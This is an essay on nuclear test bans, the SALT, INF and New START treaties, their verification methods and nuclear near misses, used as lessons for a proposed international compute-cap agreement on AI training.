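The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, when governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva needed consensus and could not reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Bill Clinton signed the treaty with the pen that Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

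The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga, which is not one of the 44, became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

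The network built to detect violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. Its roughly 300 stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. In 2006, when it was only partly complete, the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no clear case of a country violating a test ban treaty, though some cases are unclear. In 1979, for example, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that nobody has conclusively explained.

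Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996, most recently North Korea in 2017. That restraint now looks less secure. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. Sensors alone may not be enough to check such an accusation, because distant stations can miss a very small explosion in a closed chamber. The treaty allows on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but only once it is in force. The monitoring network is also short of money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

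### The draft agreement of November 2025

A compute cap resembles the 1974 threshold because developers could still train AI systems, but only up to a set size. The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes a full draft text. The four researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until scientists can build it safely.

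The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, where decisions need consensus and either can veto the acts of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The draft counts compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic calculations of a chip, and sets three thresholds:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
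- Nobody may give a model that already existed when the agreement began more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first see the code and the data.

Smaller training runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft would require any larger group of chips to be in declared facilities under inspection.

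The draft sets its limit below the training compute of systems that were already in wide use, whereas the 1974 treaty set its limit far below the largest bombs but still allowed a powerful one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of them, so the draft lets people use old models and restricts only how far they can improve them.

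The draft would also restrict research. The technical body would classify work as "controlled" or "banned" if it makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or improves AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

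No nuclear test ban restricted research as much as the draft agreement would. The treaties banned explosions but left weapons scientists free to calculate, simulate and experiment with components, and the United States has spent heavily on that work since 1992. As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment of its creation. But that law kept American knowledge from other countries and did not stop American research. The draft would require each government to stop its own scientists from making discoveries and to convince a rival that it had done so. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they propose interviews and whistleblower protections. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement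 does not yet exist.

### How a fixed cap erodes

The research restrictions are there because developers keep learning to get more from the same compute. If training methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at a fixed cap is equivalent to a run gᵗ times as large when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, so after three years the equivalent run is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as large. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could then train a model that originally needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the same limit on capability, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

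The result depends heavily on *g*, and researchers disagree about its value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) gives the newest estimate, that the compute needed for pre-training halves every 8.4 months. That makes *g* about 2.7. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages that refine the model's behaviour and reasoning, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

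In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho counts both stages and gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by fitting a line through the cheapest models to reach each level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6× when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

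| Estimate | *g* per year | Worth of a run at a fixed cap after three years | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4 times | 9.8 |
| Tadepalli | 2.7 | 20 times | 4.7 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 27 times | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 216 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000 times | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60 | about 200,000 times | 1.1 |

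The last column matters most for the draft agreement, because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. If *g* is 10 and nobody changes the thresholds, within two years a developer could, without telling anyone, train a model that would have been illegal at the outset. After three years the same 16 chips could train such a model in less than a day.

All of these figures are uncertain. Most come from lists of published models, whose training compute outsiders often have to guess. Comparing individual models can also give implausible results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, *g* would be 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million. Some gains also come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the usual accounting ignores the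 compute used to train the larger model. Under a cap, developers could not keep training larger models to distill from, though they could still use existing ones.

A cap on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which better methods helped more in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If measured progress mostly reflects the growth of training runs, freezing their size should reduce *g*. However, the experiments used runs millions of times smaller than frontier ones, so the result offers some hope but is too weak to base a treaty on.

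AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect. They need chips to run on, which a cap on training leaves available. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed stock of compute and human researchers, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. The result is most sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers would do far less good once AI can replace them, and concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the higher estimates of *g* are right, a compute cap without such limits would restrain AI for a year or two.

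Governments could also keep lowering the cap. The draft allows the head of the technical body to lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States or China could therefore weaken the agreement without breaching it, by refusing to agree to a lower cap.

### Warheads under the threshold

The 150-kiloton limit also became less effective. Designers tested larger warheads at reduced yield and calculated how they would perform at full yield. The American W88, with an estimated yield of 475 kilotons, entered service at the end of the 1980s although the treaty prohibited testing it at full yield.

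Better guidance also made small warheads more useful. The power to destroy a hardened target, such as a missile silo, grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield and falls with the square of the miss distance, so halving the miss distance has the same effect as increasing the yield eightfold. By public estimates, the miss distance of Trident missiles with the same 100-kiloton warhead fell from about 400 metres in 1979 to about 100 metres in the early 1990s. That is equivalent to a 64-fold increase in yield, or about 1.5 times a year, which is close to the lowest estimate for AI.

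The nuclear limit could survive this erosion because it was never the main thing that kept either side safe, and because the treaty still capped the quantity it named. A 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974. A compute cap would be harder to keep effective because governments would be using the number of operations as a proxy for what the finished model can do, and the relationship between the two changes every year.

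### Growing compute during a pause

Even if no one discovered a better training method, growing stocks of chips would weaken an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both pause frontier development while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower began secret work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it began two years later, it would need 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips to close the same gap.

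The leader has to detect a breach and respond within a limited time. As that time shrinks, the leader must monitor more intensively, until the agreement costs more than it is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Matching commitments to safety research extend the original period to 25.5 months.

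The figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but the mechanism applies to the MIRI draft, which bans better chips while allowing factories to keep making existing ones. The Soviet head start of nearly eight months in 1961 was not decisive because both sides already had large arsenals. A pause in AI would be much more fragile if a lead of that length were enough to win.

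## Strategic arms treaties from SALT to New START

The test bans limited experiments, and from 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited the weapons themselves, mainly strategic ones, which can reach the other country's homeland: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, missiles on submarines, and long-range bombers. Each government wanted to check that the other kept to the limits, so what negotiators counted changed as monitoring improved. In 1972 they counted missile silos, which satellites could photograph, and in 2010 the warheads on individual missiles, which required inspectors.

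### The agreements of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and in May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. One of them, the *Interim Agreement*, better known as SALT I, barred both countries from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers. That left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each side had to scrap older launchers to reach those figures. It was to last five years.

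The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences because a side that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through. It allowed each country two defended areas, and from 1974 only one, with at most 100 interceptors.

SALT I did not cover bombers, mobile launchers or the number of warheads. The last omission mattered most, because both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, a design known as MIRV. The talks were due to open in 1968 but started a year late, and during the delay the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The reference article *SALT Treaties* says that the negotiations placed no restrictions on MIRVs as a result. The American lead was temporary, because Soviet missiles were larger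 and could eventually carry more warheads. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of MIRVs. AI developers under a compute cap could likewise put their effort into something the cap does not limit, such as better algorithms.

Each side checked the other with its own satellites. Digging a silo takes many months, so analysts could follow the excavation and concrete work by comparing successive photographs. The agreement barred each party from interfering with the other's satellites and other national technical means, and from deliberately concealing things to defeat them. The American delegation stressed that the ban on concealment applied to submarines in their fitting-out yards, where a roof over the dock could hide the work. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled queries.

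Counting silos did not prevent disputes over missile size. The two sides agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10–15%, but they never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". The United States announced its own definition on the day of the signing. The Soviet Union then replaced some light missiles with much larger ones, and the United States had no agreed definition to enforce.

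### The INF Treaty and the watch at the factory gate

The Soviet SS-20 was a medium-range missile on a mobile launcher that could move at night, so satellites could not count it. In the first round of talks on such missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to dislike the idea too. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

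The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846, or 2,692 in total, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because finding a single missile proves a violation. The treaty covered only missiles, so each side could keep the nuclear material from the warheads.

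The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection:

- At the start, inspectors visited declared sites and compared the missiles there with lists that the two governments had exchanged.
- They watched crews destroy missiles by burning, crushing, exploding or launching them.
- When a base closed, they confirmed that it no longer held banned missiles.
- They could visit a declared site at short notice 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and ten times a year for another five.
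- They kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country.

In the first three years, 129 American inspection teams and 64 American escort teams took part in the destruction of missiles, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

Permanent monitoring began in July 1988, with up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia and the same number at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because the plant assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and its first stage looked identical to the banned SS-20's. Opening every canister would have exposed a legal weapon, so the Americans developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and show little else. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

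### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted by fixed rules. Every missile of a given type counted as the same number of warheads, whatever it actually carried. The largest Soviet missile, for example, counted as ten. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried, so real totals could exceed 6,000.

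START added several verification methods to satellite monitoring. The parties exchanged lists of their weapons and sites and reported changes to them. Missiles on test flights radio measurements back to their makers. START largely barred the parties from encrypting these signals and required them to exchange tapes of them, so that each could estimate how many warheads the other's missiles could carry. American inspectors also continued to monitor the missile plant at Votkinsk. By the time START expired in December 2009, American inspectors had made more than 600 visits in the former Soviet Union, and Russian inspectors had made more than 400 in the United States.

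New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It still counted each bomber as one warhead, but it counted the actual number of warheads on each missile.

1. Twice a year each government gave the other a database with the numbers and locations of its weapons, and an identifying code for every missile and bomber.
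2. When a missile left the factory, moved between bases or went for scrap, its owner sent a notification, usually within five days.
3. Each government compared these reports with its satellite pictures.
4. Up to 18 times a year, inspectors flew in at short notice and named a base. Its commander told them how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check.
5. The crew removed its nose cone and put a cover over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes underneath. If the hosts said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

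Checking a single missile was useful because the hosts did not know in advance which one the inspectors would choose, and a mismatch with the database would discredit all of it. The cover hid the warheads' design from the inspectors. By early 2023 the two sides had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. New START dropped the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, which Russia had come to resent.

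### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom make agreements like these, even though rivals who limited their forces by agreement could keep the same balance of power for less money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also gives the visitors information that would help them attack it. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, inadequate because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

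In their model, state A monitors state B, which could arm in secret. In each period, arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states the cost of an arms race, a total of *S*, which A can use to reward B for complying. *G* is what B would gain by arming successfully, compared with being caught, and δ, which is less than one, discounts the future. B has no reason to cheat if

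δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose that *G* is five times *S*, and ignore *k* and δ. If cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, A needs to detect 44% of failed attempts, and if the chance is 15%, A needs to detect 71%. Monitoring therefore has to be closer when a state can arm faster.

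The second condition is that monitoring must leave B secure. The more inspectors learn, the better A would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point A would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so B will not allow that much monitoring. An agreement is possible only if A needs less monitoring than B can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could see them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed his weapons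 programmes and protected his life. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Coe and Vaynman's third case is the Cold War, where they compare SALT I with a similar American proposal of 1964. The 1964 plan would have frozen the number of missiles, which only inspectors could check, and they found that American officials privately disliked the inspections they were proposing. By 1972 satellites could count launchers, and the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

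The change in the nuclear balance is another possible explanation, besides the satellites. In 1964 the Soviet Union had about 5,200 warheads and the United States about 31,000, so a freeze would have locked in Soviet inferiority, as Coe and Vaynman note. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more silos than the United States. Both explanations could be true, but comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot show which mattered more.

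The evidence is mostly archival, and the three cases were chosen for variety. The arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large these races were, but not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement. The argument for the trade-off rests on the documents, which are convincing for Iraq and the INF talks because officials on both sides described the problem themselves.

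Interwar aircraft are the most useful comparison for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that a dual-use technology is hardest to control when its military and civil versions look alike and both are spread through the economy. Frontier AI fits that description. Coe and Vaynman note that banning all motor vehicles, civil as well as military, would have removed the need to tell them apart, but would have placed a very heavy burden on civilians. Nobody tried this between the wars. A compute cap on every large training run takes the same approach.

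### Did the treaties bound the race?

The table lists the main events alongside estimates of warheads, including retired ones not yet dismantled. The figures up to 2009 come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), a page they have since updated.

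| Year | Event | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First bombs | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 235 | 1 | 236 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 29,459 | 4,238 | 33,977 |
| 1972 | SALT I and ABM Treaty | 27,912 | 14,478 | 42,810 |
| 1986 | Peak | 24,401 | 45,000 | 70,481 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty signed | 24,344 | 43,000 | 68,479 |
| 1991 | START signed | 17,287 | 35,000 | 53,562 |
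| 1994 | START takes effect | 12,555 | 29,000 | 42,715 |
| 2002 | United States leaves ABM Treaty | 10,475 | 19,000 | 30,425 |
| 2009 | START expires | 9,400 | 13,000 | 23,100 |
| 2026 | New START expires | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

The Soviet figures are uncertain, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) put the Soviet peak at about 40,700 warheads rather than 45,000. In both estimates, the world total kept rising for 14 years after SALT I. It grew by nearly 28,000 warheads, and all of that growth was Soviet. The American total had peaked in 1966, before any treaty limited warheads or launchers, and it kept falling slowly even as the United States added warheads to its long-range missiles.

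Sceptics conclude that the treaties reflected political change rather than caused it. The steepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. By 1994, when START took effect, the world's nuclear stockpile had already fallen 39% from its peak. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit current or recent agreements for reductions that mostly happened in the 1990s.

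The INF Treaty also followed a change in Moscow. Gorbachev's advisers came to think that the Soviet military opposed inspections mainly to hide its disorder. When the chief of the General Staff objected in August 1986 that foreigners would see "all that shame", the Politburo overruled him. *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman, describes a wider pattern in which uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest makes agreements between adversaries possible.

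Defenders of the treaties point to what the treaties achieved within their scope. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and other treaties with stabilising the competition and making it more predictable. The 1972 freeze on silos held, and neither power built a nationwide missile defence while the ABM Treaty lasted. The defence limit is weaker evidence than it looks, because missile defence was expensive and did not work well, and the United States closed its only permitted site in 1976. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) names three reasons a government may want a treaty (disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all of them in the ABM Treaty.

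The treaties probably had little effect on the size of the arsenals before the mid-1980s. After that, they gave each side a way to confirm cuts that political changes had made possible. Short-range weapons, which the treaties did not cover, show why this mattered. Russia has an estimated 1,794 of them, but no inspector has ever counted them, and nobody outside Russia knows how many it destroyed after 1991.

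### How long agreement took

The first test ban came 18 years after the first bomb, SALT I came after 27 years and the INF Treaty after 42. Counting from the first Soviet test, the delays were 14, 23 and 38 years. By the time of SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 42,000 warheads between them.

Several causes of the delay were specific to the time. The United States had no photographic satellites until 1960, the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze while it was far behind, and it refused inspections at home until Gorbachev. Once verification methods existed, agreement could come much faster. Negotiators completed New START in about a year, largely because they inherited definitions, databases and experienced inspectors from START. Governments that want to limit AI quickly would therefore benefit from developing the monitoring first. If China refuses any limit until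 it has caught up, however, better monitoring will not shorten the wait.

### Violations and withdrawals

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because one further inland could help guide a missile defence. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to demolish it.

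In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and Russia denied it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and China's growing force of medium-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

The National Institute for Public Policy argues in an August 2026 paper that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps honouring agreements after its opponents have stopped. The record partly supports this. About six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission that it violated the ABM Treaty, and five between the American accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty and the American withdrawal. But patience worked at Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union never finished the radar, and the ABM Treaty survived. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, people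 often misunderstand the effects of violations.

The United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of a breach. On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice, because he wanted a defence against small arsenals such as the one North Korea might build. Russia called the decision a mistake, and the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, it renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. No new arms race followed immediately, and the world's nuclear stockpiles kept falling. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

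New START failed in stages. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying the United States had obstructed Russian inspectors, according to SpaceWar. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States wants a new agreement instead, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

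The United States and Russia have reportedly agreed to keep talking, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says both seem poised to deploy more weapons. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, expects that new warheads will soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than old ones leave them.

### What the exits imply for an AI agreement

These treaties let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", usually after six months' notice. This was tolerable because leaving gave a state little immediate advantage. A country that left SALT I would still have had to dig silos, in view of satellites, while its rival's submarines remained able to retaliate. But after leaving a compute cap, a country could start a banned training run on the day its notice ended, using chips it already owned for lawful commercial work. For six months' notice to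 be as safe in an AI agreement, the agreement would have to limit the number of chips as well as their use, or keep monitoring them for some time after a party had left.

A slow response to violations would also be more dangerous under an AI agreement. The United States could spend five years arguing about a Russian cruise missile because its own arsenal still deterred Russia. During an AI pause, a rival's secret work could succeed within months, as in Gan's model. An AI agreement would need to settle in advance what counts as a breach, who decides, and what the other side may do while a dispute is unresolved.

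The INF Treaty came under strain because China, which was not a party, was free to build the missiles it banned. An American–Chinese cap on AI training would come under the same strain if companies in other countries neared the limit, and they might do so much faster than China built its missiles. Treaties are also vulnerable to domestic politics. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty and Trump from the INF Treaty without a Senate vote. An AI agreement would probably start as an executive understanding, which a new president could drop even more easily.

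New START also shows how an agreement can end without either party deciding to end it. The treaty had an expiry date and allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so after that the limits would lapse unless both acted. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, so they lasted until a party chose to withdraw. Even a permanent AI agreement could lose its force without a withdrawal if either government declined to lower the compute cap.

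## Nuclear near misses and what eight decades without nuclear war can show

The strategic treaties limited launchers and warheads but did little about false alarms, exercises that resembled attacks, or officers who had lost contact with their superiors. On several occasions, one of these could have led to nuclear use but did not. Historians call such events near misses and disagree about how close they came to nuclear use. How close they came affects how much credit any policy deserves for the long peace.

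### A submarine off Cuba

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American ships and aircraft had pursued one of them, B-59, until its batteries ran low, and destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface.

Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on the submarine B-59, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, could not reach Moscow and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die. He then got his temper under control, consulted two officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and surfaced.

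Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft were passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and firing their cannon, and searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky. He decided that war had begun and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. This account is published by the National Security Archive (2022), an American institute that publishes declassified documents.

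Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he left out his own part in his only known public statement on the events, a talk in Moscow reproduced as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997). He described only a hypothetical captain who might have dived by instinct and believed he was at war. The commanders' December 1962 draft report to Moscow does not mention the incident, and they kept it quiet for almost 40 years.

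Events on a third submarine suggest that Savitsky's order might have met another obstacle. According to the National Security Archive, the submarine's weapons security officer told its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing it anyway, "because we would go up with it if we did". It is unknown whether the officer on B-59 would have enforced the same rule against a furious captain.

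### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979 computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that technicians had been testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. Press reports had incorrectly said that an operator loaded a training tape by mistake.

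Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum, relays the reassuring account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found nothing. Officers noticed such discrepancies within a minute and dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Brown concluded that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

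NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. In May and June 1980 its computers produced three more false alerts, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers blamed the June alerts on a failed 46-cent chip, but they could not make it fail again. The Pentagon included a separate test computer in its remedies only after these alerts.

The most famous story about the November 1979 false alarm may describe one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that an aide, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association,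 dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits the hour of the call better, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. Odom had also received a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 about a missile supposedly launched off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

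The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after its forces shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. New warning satellites reported one American missile, then four more, with the highest level of confidence. Sunlight had set off their sensors. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he later put the odds that it was real at 50/50. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and radar had not confirmed them.

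According to a study by Chatham House, a London policy institute, someone else could easily have been on duty instead of Petrov. He was covering for a sick colleague, and he knew how the main computer could go wrong because he was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging it.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. At least three levels of command stood between him and any decision, and the warning may have reached the General Staff automatically. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If so, a mistaken report from Petrov could have raised the alert but not launched missiles. According to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025), however, Moscow's doctrine was to launch on warning.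 The historian Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, which suggests that it was not expecting an attack.

The Soviet Union learned from the error. According to an analysis on armscontrol.ru, the following year it apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the American missile fields from a second angle, so that the sun could not interfere with both views at once.

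### An exercise and a research rocket

In the second week of November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year the staff used new message formats and simulated moving through every alert level. Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on an unusual alert. American signals intelligence later indicated that this alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

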